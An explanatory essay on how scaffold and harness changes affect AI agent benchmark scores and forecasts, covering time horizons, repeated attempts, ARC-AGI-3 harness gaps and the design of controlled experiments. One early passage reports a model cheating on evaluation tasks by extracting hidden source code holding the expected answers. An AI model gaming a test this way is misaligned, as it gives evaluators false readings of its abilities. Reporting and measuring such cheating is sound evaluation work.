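The faster models improve, the less time a given scaffold gain saves compared with waiting for a better model. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the time horizon at about 10x a year, compared with roughly 3x before 2024. At those rates, the horizon doubles in about 3.6 months now and took about 7.6 months before, so a scaffold that doubles it saves less than half as much time as it would have then.

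The forecast depends on the value of g at the target date. If a scaffold doubles the horizon of today's models, but later models learn in training to do most of what it does, it may multiply their horizon by only 1.1. With horizons doubling every four months, the scaffold would then bring the date forward by about two weeks instead of four months.

We can also convert gains on other benchmarks into horizon gains if we assume they carry over to METR's tasks. In METR's model, the log-odds of success fall by β each time the task length doubles, so a scaffold that adds δ to the log-odds at every length multiplies the horizon by 2^(δ/β). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.57. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.25 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified. If that gain carried over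 to METR's tasks, it would multiply the horizon by about 1.36, and models would reach a given horizon less than two months earlier. METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct gave no sign that it carries over.

A scaffold can also change a model's measured horizon without changing what the model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, a difference equal to about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR considers neither figure robust and believes a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

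## Which gains follow a curve: added computation compared with new designs

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity to put on the horizontal axis. Some scaffold changes provide one, such as making ten attempts at a task instead of one, or using two million tokens instead of one million. The scaffold's scores at several such settings form a curve. Adding a file editor or a new way of storing notes doesn't provide such a quantity. A scaffold either includes the editor or doesn't, so there is no curve to extend from its score without the editor to its score with it.

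### Repeated attempts

Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. Doubling from 10 to 20 attempts adds 23 points, and doubling again to 40 adds about 11.

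The formula applies to one task at a time, so the curve for a benchmark is the average of the curves for its tasks. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead gives a curve that is too steep. The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a system solves 10% of tasks at the first attempt. In the first, every task has p = 0.1. In the second, a tenth of the tasks have p = 0.6, four tenths have p = 0.1, and the system can never solve the remaining half.

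| Attempts | Solved at least once, equal tasks | Solved at least once, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% |
| 20 | 88% | 45% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

On the mixed benchmark, the system solves almost all the easy tasks within a few attempts and never solves the impossible ones, so further attempts add almost nothing. An analyst who knew only the 10% average would forecast 88% after 20 attempts, nearly twice the true figure.

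The far end of the curve depends on how many tasks are almost impossible. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Hard benchmarks have more tasks near zero than an even spread would give. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, with a between 0 and 1, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−a). With a = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a forecaster can fit it to the first hundred attempts and extend it to a thousand. But the forecaster can't tell from a hundred attempts whether a task has a success rate of 1 in 10,000 or is impossible, so the real curve may flatten while the fitted line keeps falling.

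### Picking the right attempt

A system that has to submit one answer can use the extra attempts only if it can identify which ones succeeded. If it picks at random, its success rate is still p. With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance that a correct answer exists and a 10% chance of submitting it. A majority vote doesn't necessarily help either. If the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

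*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown and colleagues, studied repeated sampling directly. As Rodionov summarises it, generating more candidate solutions raises the share of problems for which at least one is correct, but a system benefits only if it can identify a correct one.

An imperfect checker puts a limit on the gain. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits the first answer that the checker accepts. The checker accepts any one attempt with probability A = pt + (1 − p)f, so the chance of submitting a correct answer within k attempts is

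(pt/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^k]

The table gives the results for p = 0.1.

| Checker | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | No limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 1% of wrong answers | 59% | 80% | 91% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 43% | 49% | 50% |

The last checker is right nine times out of ten, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones nine to one, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Once the curve has levelled off, only a better checker, which is a design change, can raise the score.

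### Reasoning effort and token budgets

A system can also use extra computation within a single attempt by reasoning longer before each action, and many models have a setting that controls this reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots some models at several effort levels and reports that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. Similarly, METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

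The slope of such a curve depends on the tasks. For Rodionov's unmodified coding agent, raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 23 points on ARC-AGI-3 but only 3 on Terminal-Bench. The higher setting used 72% more tokens on ARC-AGI-3 and 28% more on Terminal-Bench, by a weighted count that includes output tokens in full and gives input tokens much less weight.

An effort setting is also a poor measure of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and costs at six effort settings in two scaffolds, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The score depends on how many game levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with human players.

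| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

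In the Standard harness, the score rises with effort from low to max, but the cost falls from medium to max, perhaps because a system that understands a game needs fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. Astra scores twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. On a plot of score against cost, the most expensive setting would be 27 points below the cheapest.

Every score in the Provider Adapter harness is close to 100%, so more effort can raise scores there very little. A curve of score against effort therefore applies only to the scaffold it was measured on, and the curve from the Standard harness does not predict the scores in the Provider Adapter harness.

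### Two ways of remembering a game

On 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, ARC Prize reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different effort levels, but at max effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points.

The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep building on earlier work.

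More computation can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter run cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

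The gain here also depends on the baseline. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep it available. A baseline scaffold that removes this reasoning deprives the model of something it has learned to rely on, so part of the gain comes from restoring it. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface that allows fair comparisons between providers, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores.

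Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Measured in the Standard harness, the new model accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference. The other 37 come from changing the harness and effort level.

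### Why a design has no axis

By August, a forecaster trying to predict Astra's score in the Provider Adapter could have known that two similar settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives 88%, and adding the same gain in log-odds gives 87%. The actual score at max effort was 98.6%. Either forecast gets the direction and most of the size of the gain right, but predicts a gap from a perfect score about nine times the actual one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used the public games and its own version of the software, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games that are not public.

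That forecast was possible only because someone had already built the design and measured it on another model. Before July, the available data were scores in the official harness for various models and effort levels. Retaining reasoning was not an increase in effort or any other quantity in those data, so extending a trend in them could not have predicted its effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort can score very differently depending on the design. The scores come from two experiments on the 25 public games, so they are not strictly comparable.

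| Scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official ARC-AGI-3 harness | 13.3% |
| The same with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general coding agent, with files, a shell and Python | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's agent written for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

Numbering these scaffolds from 1 to 4 would only record the order of their scores, so we could not use a line fitted to those numbers to work out what a fifth scaffold contains.

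Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating AI progress in general is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but much less reliable for tasks it can't do at all. The same problem arises when a scaffold change lets a model run code for the first time, because scores from before the change are little help in predicting performance on tasks that require running code.

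### One instruction in three environments

Small design changes are harder to classify because they often change the amount of computation as well. Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction is an example. The control program responded to the model's reports only with a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary, and an instruction to continue.

Rodionov developed the instruction on the games of ARC-AGI-3 and then tested it unchanged on two other benchmarks. On AGI Maze, a set of grid labyrinths, it raised the mean score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, while token costs rose by 7% to 40%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests practical command-line work, the score changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, so the gain did not clearly carry over. Only running the agent on Terminal-Bench could show this.

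Rodionov also compared the general agent with two agents that had rules specific to ARC-AGI-3. In one, a script restarted a game after a loss, and the model was instructed to leave restarts to the script. The other organised past observations by level and attempt, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. Neither agent gave the model new facts about the games. The table gives each score with the number of weighted tokens used, in millions.

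| Model and effort | Original prompt | Stop and report | Stop and report, scripted restarts | ARC-AGI-3-specific agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

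Scores and token use rise together in every row, but comparing rows gives some idea of whether extra computation explains the gains. With GPT-5.5, the original prompt at extra-high effort scored 50.5% using 16.1 million tokens, while scripted restarts at high effort scored 45.9% using 42.2 million. Raising the effort therefore achieved a similar score with less than half the tokens. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the new instruction raised the score by 6.5 points and token use by only 2%. Extra computation probably doesn't explain that gain, although each score is an average of only three runs through the games.

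Extra experience did not reliably help either. Rodionov gave the agents seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, they raised the score by a little over 2 points and more than doubled the cost. A forecaster could plot the score against the number of tutorials, but the curve would slope down for GPT-5.5 and up for GPT-5.6 Sol.

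### Five scaffolds and 184 solved issues

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to estimate how much of a model's ability a scaffold leaves unused. It compares five leading open-source scaffolds that had all run GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports. The best scaffold solved 147 of them. Together, the five solved 184, including 52 that every scaffold solved. The paper concludes that the same model could have solved 37 more than it did with the best scaffold, and attributes the loss to the scaffold's design.

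Random variation could produce the same result. Four more runs of the best scaffold would also have solved some of the 153 issues that its first run missed. An average success rate of under 7% per run on those issues would be enough to solve 37 of them.

Data from other systems suggest that this is plausible. Liu and Han found that rerunning an unchanged system altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, which would be 39 of these 300 issues. If all of the instability came from issues that the system solves half the time, there would have to be 78 of them, because such an issue changes its outcome in half of all pairs of runs. The first run would fail on about 39, and four more runs would solve all but a sixteenth of those, or about 37. That equals the supposed design loss, but partly by luck. Liu and Han's figure comes from newer models on especially hard tasks, and the result would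 change if the unstable issues had other success rates.

Scaffold design still affected the average score. The other four scaffolds each solved between 102 and 119 of the 184 issues, and the best scaffold solved 28 more than the next best. By comparison, the difference between two runs of the same system would have a standard deviation of about 8 issues, even if a fifth of the issues changed outcome from run to run.

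The evidence therefore supports a real difference between the best scaffold and the rest, but not the claim that the best one missed 37 issues because of its design. An experimenter could test that claim by running the best scaffold five times and counting the issues it solves at least once. If the count is about 184, the variety of scaffolds added nothing beyond extra attempts. A count near 160 would mean that other designs solve issues that the best one usually can't. In either case, a working system would not score 184, because it would have to run all five scaffolds and then rely on a checker to recognise the correct fix.

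### Automated search for better scaffolds

Another way to look for unused performance is to have a program redesign the scaffold and measure how much the score rises. Hao and colleagues built a program in which a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads records of a weaker model's attempts, works out why they succeeded or failed, and edits the weaker model's prompts, tools and memory. The program learns from about 20 tasks in each setting, and the final test uses the rest.

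With GPT-5 mini as the weaker model, the redesigned scaffolds averaged 66.2% over 13 test settings. The best of three hand-designed methods averaged 60.1%, and the best rival automated method averaged 60.6%. The hand-designed methods were general techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism. The 6-point gain over them shows that simple designs can be improved, but not necessarily that a scaffold engineers have tuned for months can be.

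The gain also varied widely. On problems that use the NumPy library, the score was 77.0%, against 64.5% for the best hand-designed method. On bug reports, the gain was 1.4 points for the Django project (three more tasks out of 211) and 1.8 points for SymPy (one more out of 55), differences that could easily be chance.

Whether an automated search finds a better scaffold depends on the search method and on the model that designs the scaffolds. Two other automated methods, ADAS and AgentSquare, averaged 55.6% and 58.6%, below the best hand-designed method. When Hao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the designer too, the redesigned scaffolds failed to beat the hand-designed ones in most areas. A search that finds no gain therefore doesn't prove that the current scaffold is close to the best.

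Gains could be plotted against the number of redesigns. Hao and colleagues plotted the success rate on 20 coding tasks over four rounds of edits, and it rose steadily. But the program edited each scaffold using one task and then tested it on the same task, so the curve partly shows how well the scaffold fit that task. The automatic improvements in *HarnessCompass* had the same problem, with a gain more than twice as large on the tasks that guided them as on other tasks. A useful curve would plot scores on unseen tasks after each round, but it would still describe only one search program with one designer model.

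### A model that predicts which structure works best

The strongest case that design gains are predictable comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models in five structures on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, for 260 combinations in total. The structures were

- single: one agent does all the work
- independent: several agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them
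- centralised: a lead agent divides the work and checks the results
- decentralised: the agents debate with one another
- hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange messages directly

Tools and prompts were the same in every structure. The table gives average success rates over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best structure with several agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
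| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +28.2 points |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −22.2 |

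Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how well the work divides. Several agents can study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, and a lead agent can combine what they find. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, so splitting it among agents creates messages and repeated work.

They then fitted a regression that predicts the success rate of any combination. Its inputs include a general capability score for the model, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score, and measurements of each structure, such as how many extra turns it takes. To test it, they divided the combinations into five groups and predicted the success rates in each group using a regression fitted to the other four. The predictions explained 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across the groups).

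Most of that predictive power depends little on the structure. A simpler regression, using only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. Going from its 4 parameters to the full version's 20 improved the fit by about one percentage point. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, the full version scores −236.3 and the simple one −238.8. The full version's score is the worst of the four the paper compares, although the paper describes it as the best.

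Replacing the capability score with each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks raised the explained share to 41%, but getting that average requires running the model on those benchmarks first.

The regression did much better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It identified the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that used only model capability. This could help someone choose among these structures for a familiar kind of task. But the held-out combinations came from the same six benchmarks as those used to fit the regression. A tougher baseline would be to pick whichever structure worked best for the other models on the same benchmark.

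Predicting results on a new benchmark is harder. Kim and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time and describe predicting absolute success rates in this test as a challenge. On BrowseComp-Plus, which was already in the data, the average error in predicting newer models' results with multi-agent structures was 6.1 points, about twice the gain from the best structure there.

Kim and colleagues consider it their most robust finding that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This rule held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Workbench is an exception in the table's averages, since it gained from extra agents despite a single-agent score of 62.9%.

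The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than it looks. The relevant regression term, the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis. It is no longer significant after correction for testing many terms or after allowing for similarities within each benchmark. The single agent's score by itself passes both checks, but its positive coefficient means that scores tend to be higher where a single agent already does well, which is a different claim from the rule. The 45% threshold also depends on a coefficient for the number of agents that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

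The experiment also had practical limits. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination ran on only 20 tasks, so the results are uncertain by about 20 points either way. Kim and colleagues did not tune prompts for individual models. They say all the structures were matched for reasoning tokens, but they report that the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid, even though its success rate was only 1.4 points higher. Both can be true only if the matching leaves out some tokens, perhaps those in messages between agents.

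The number of agents is an input that can be scaled, and Kim and colleagues varied it from one to nine with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in the decentralised structure. They also fitted a formula in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. But with three agents, the independent structure took 11 turns on average and the decentralised one took 26, so this curve also depends on the design.

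The regression lacks the inputs it needs for a new design. Kim and colleagues measured properties such as extra turns and repeated work from records of actual runs, and used one value per structure for all benchmarks. A sixth structure would have no values until someone built and ran it.

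## How to run a controlled experiment on a scaffold change

A controlled experiment on a scaffold changes only the scaffold. Many published comparisons also changed something else, such as the tools, the model version or the amount of tuning. For example, an engineer might test whether a plain shell loop solves more tasks when a rater checks each answer before submission.

### Planning the comparison

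The engineer first writes down the claim, naming the model, the tasks, the baseline, the budget and the measure of success. "The rater helps" is too vague to test, but "with this model and at most 2 million tokens per task, adding the rater raises the share of tasks solved" could be shown to be false. Committing to one claim in advance stops the engineer from making twenty comparisons and reporting the best one. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, requires preregistration for a similar reason.

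The claim being tested also determines how much has to stay the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators always to score every system in the same way. It allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. Tuning the prompt separately for each scaffold measures the best score each can reach, while using the same prompt throughout measures what the scaffold adds with that prompt, and the two results may differ. The guidance is mainly about simpler tests than agent benchmarks, but it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

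The next step is to pin the model to a dated version and record its settings, such as reasoning effort. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the effect can look like the scaffold's. Alternating the two scaffolds, rather than running one this week and the other next week, protects against changes in the provider's service. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though Anthropic has not measured this formally.

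The test tasks should be ones that nobody used to build the scaffold. Suppose the engineer tries 20 equally good versions of the rater's prompt, once each on the same 100 tasks. If a rerun changes the outcome of 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiments, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best of the 20 versions will look almost 5 points better than the average. Testing the winning version on new tasks removes this false gain. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research, used three tasks to tune its own scaffold and five others to test it.

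The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a checklist for experiments like this. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI published in July 2025, summarises what it asks of researchers:

- choose an appropriate baseline and a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot
- keep test data out of development, and deal properly with differences between development and test tasks
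- report negative results as well as positive ones, in a consistent format
- find and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help

A pilot is cheap and shows how often runs crash, how many tokens they use and how often the two scaffolds disagree. The engineer needs the disagreement rate to work out the size of the main experiment. AISI wants to know the upper limit of what a model can do, so it makes sense for its staff to keep improving a scaffold until it works well. In a comparison, though, improving only the new scaffold will make the baseline look worse than it is.

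### How many tasks a 5-point gain needs

Experimenters commonly use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the scaffolds are equally good, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. To detect a gain of δ, they need to run each scaffold on

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

tasks. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two standards, and V is the variance of the difference in outcomes.

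If the two scaffolds run on separate sets of tasks and both solve about half, each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so V is 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gain then requires 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 tasks per scaffold and 3,140 runs in all. Much of this variance comes from the chance that one set of tasks is easier than the other.

Running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes that source of error. Tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise. If the outcomes differ on 15% of tasks, a gain of 5 points means the new scaffold alone solves 10% and the old one alone solves 5%. V is then 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the engineer needs about 460 tasks, or about 930 runs in all.

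The saving appears only if the analysis also compares the two versions task by task. With 460 tasks, the rater version might solve 46 that the plain loop fails and fail 23 that the plain loop solves. The gain is 23 tasks, or 5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 8.5 points. An analyst who compares only the two totals gets an interval of −1.5 to 11.5 points from the same data and can't rule out that the rater has no effect.

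The 15% figure is an assumption and may be too low. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. If runs vary independently from task to task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means a rerun changes the outcome of about 22% of them. Two different scaffolds with that much noise would disagree at least as often, so the engineer would need about 700 tasks instead of 460.

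### Repeating runs

Repeated runs average out this noise, but they help only up to a point because they can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to suit one scaffold. The table assumes that the scaffolds disagree on 15% of tasks in single runs, and that 13 of those 15 percentage points come from the same randomness that changes a single system's outcome on a rerun.

| Runs per task in each scaffold | Tasks needed | Total runs |
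|---|---|---|
| 1 | 463 | 926 |
| 3 | 191 | 1,146 |
| 5 | 137 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 96 | 1,920 |

If tasks are plentiful, adding tasks takes fewer runs than adding repeats. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 200 tasks, and for them repeats are the only way to detect a gain of this size. Even with unlimited repeats, the experiment would need about 55 tasks.

The analyst should average each scaffold's repeats within each task, take the difference between the scaffolds' averages on that task, and calculate the confidence interval from those differences. Counting five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks makes the interval too narrow, because attempts at the same task share its peculiarities.

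### Why an interaction takes four times as many runs

To find out whether the rater helps a new model more than an old one, the engineer has to measure the gain for each model and subtract one from the other. Each gain has its own error, and the variances add, so the difference has twice the variance of a single gain. Measuring the difference as precisely as a single gain therefore takes twice as many tasks for each model, or four times as many runs in total.

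If every condition uses the same tasks, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 930 tasks with four runs on each, or about 3,700 runs, compared with 930 runs for a single gain of that size. With separate tasks for each condition, the interaction takes about 12,560 runs and the single gain takes 3,140. An interaction therefore takes about four times as many runs as a gain of the same size. Halving the effect quadruples the sample again, so an interaction half as large as the gain would take sixteen times as many runs as the gain.

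These figures assume the two models' gains are uncorrelated across tasks. If the rater helps both models on the same tasks, some of the variation cancels and a smaller experiment is enough. Under the 15% assumption, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are just enough to detect a 5-point gain with one run per task, but too few to detect a 5-point interaction. With three runs per task in each of the four systems, about 380 tasks would be enough to detect the interaction.

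### Removing parts and crossing them

Most scaffolds have several parts, and engineers want to know which ones matter. One common design starts with the complete scaffold and removes one part at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with SWE-agent. It shows what each part adds when all the others are present. It can mislead when parts do the same job or depend on each other, as in these two invented cases:

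| Parts in the scaffold | Score when the parts overlap | Score when each part needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Planner only | 50% | 40% |
| Notes file only | 50% | 40% |
| Both | 51% | 50% |

In the overlapping case, removing either part from the complete scaffold lowers the score by only 1 point. An engineer might conclude that both are useless and delete them, which would lower the score by 11 points. When each part needs the other, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points. These losses add up to 20 points, but the two parts together contribute only 10.

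A full crossing tests every combination of parts, which avoids both mistakes. Two parts make four combinations and five make 32, which is how many *More Is Not Always Better* tested. It also gives the separate and combined scores that Lifland and colleagues lacked.

Testing every combination of parts takes fewer runs than removing the parts one at a time, because every run counts towards the estimate for every part. With five parts, each part is present in half of the runs and absent from the other half. About 3,140 runs on separate tasks, or 98 for each of the 32 combinations, can detect an average effect of 5 points for each part. Removing the parts one at a time takes six versions of the scaffold with 1,570 runs each, a total of 9,420.

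Unlike the other design, the crossing averages a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts, some of which may be scaffolds that nobody would use. Detecting a 5-point interaction between two parts still takes about 12,560 runs. Five parts make ten pairs, and if no pair interacts, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. If interactions among three or more parts are negligible, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations is enough to estimate the average effects and the pair interactions.

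### From an open instruction to a fixed procedure

An experimenter can also vary how tightly the scaffold controls the model. At one end of such a series the model gets a goal and a set of commands, and at the other a program fixes the order of the steps, as in Agentless. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested several points along this range. Their agents chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, an agent proposed a way of choosing, and a fixed program trained the model on the chosen examples and returned its test scores. The scaffolds were of three kinds:

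- open prompt: the goal, the constraints and the commands
- light guidance: a list of possible strategies, or summaries of research papers to consult when useful
- binding rules: in every round, the agent has to cite an earlier method, implement it and adapt it

With the open prompt, agents mostly made small changes to a strategy they already had. In one session, Claude Code tried a new type of strategy in only two of the ten rounds, and in most of the later rounds it only changed how many examples came from each source. Agents kept doing this under light guidance but stopped under binding rules. Under the strictest scaffold, the agent combined two earlier ideas into a method that beat the published ones with a tenth as much data.

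The series is more informative than a comparison of two scaffolds. An experimenter who compared only the open prompt with a list of strategies might have concluded that guidance is useless. Because the light scaffolds already told the agents about other methods, Kang and colleagues conclude that the agents were failing to turn knowledge into working strategies. The steps of the series still differ in several ways, since a binding procedure also changes how much the agent reads and how it spends each round. Removing the requirement to cite while keeping the requirement to implement would show whether both are necessary.

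The scores also show why the final test needs fresh tasks. Kang and colleagues count the best of the ten rounds, measured on the same tests that gave the agent its feedback. Random selection averaged 31.9 points, but the best of ten random selections reached 32.5, so picking the best added 0.6 points by chance. Claude Code with the open prompt averaged 33.7, only 0.4 above the better of two published methods, and the paper lists one score for each of those methods. Having ten tries could account for that entire lead.

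### An effect outside the planned comparison

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) compared two ways for agents to reach their tools. One was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an online service publish a list of operations for models to call, and the other was ordinary command-line programs. Every run had the same job on the code-hosting site GitHub: find an issue, make a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a request to merge it and count some files. The researchers used seven scaffolds and five models, and measured input tokens per completed run rather than success.

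One study compared MCP with the command line but could not determine which used fewer tokens. In thirteen pairs with the same model and scaffold, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. When identical runs were repeated, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, so the study treats differences of less than about twofold as unresolved. Nine of the thirteen pairs fall in that range.

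The largest consistent differences were between scaffolds. With only the command line, the median run used 14,660 tokens in PI and 410,797 in Claude Code, 28 times as many. The Claude Code figure comes from only two runs, one with a model that no other scaffold used. In a cleaner comparison, with the model held fixed, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finished the job with 17,416 tokens in a minimal scaffold called Tau and 306,490 in qwen-code, about 18 times as many.

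A study that used only one scaffold could have reached a confident and wrong conclusion about MCP. In Codex, the median MCP run cost 16 times as much as the median command-line run, but in Claude Code it cost about 40% less. Alier Forment and colleagues suggest this may be why published estimates of MCP's cost disagree by more than a factor of ten.

Comparing PI and Tau with the other scaffolds can't isolate which feature matters, because they differ in many ways. One candidate is the number of tool descriptions sent with every request. Claude Code sends 27 even with no outside services connected, so its requests start at about 22,000 tokens. Removing tool descriptions in steps from one scaffold, with everything else unchanged, would test whether their number matters.

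In an earlier version of the experiment, agents also did not always use the interface they were supposed to. Of 21 runs with MCP connected, six used only MCP, six used only the shell, six used both and three used no tools. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's GitHub credentials in the MCP runs helped more, and 11 of the 17 later MCP runs with recorded tool calls used only MCP. An experiment on a planner or a rater needs a similar check that the model used that component, because the model can ignore part of a scaffold.

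### Unequal tools and web access

Starace's ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two, so comparisons with it couldn't isolate the effect of the loop. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to prevent this by running every agent in the same type of isolated container and grading with the original research papers' scripts. The containers had the necessary software already installed, since a missing library can otherwise look like a lack of research ability. The researchers also checked that the starting code ran and contained no hint of the method the agent was supposed to discover.

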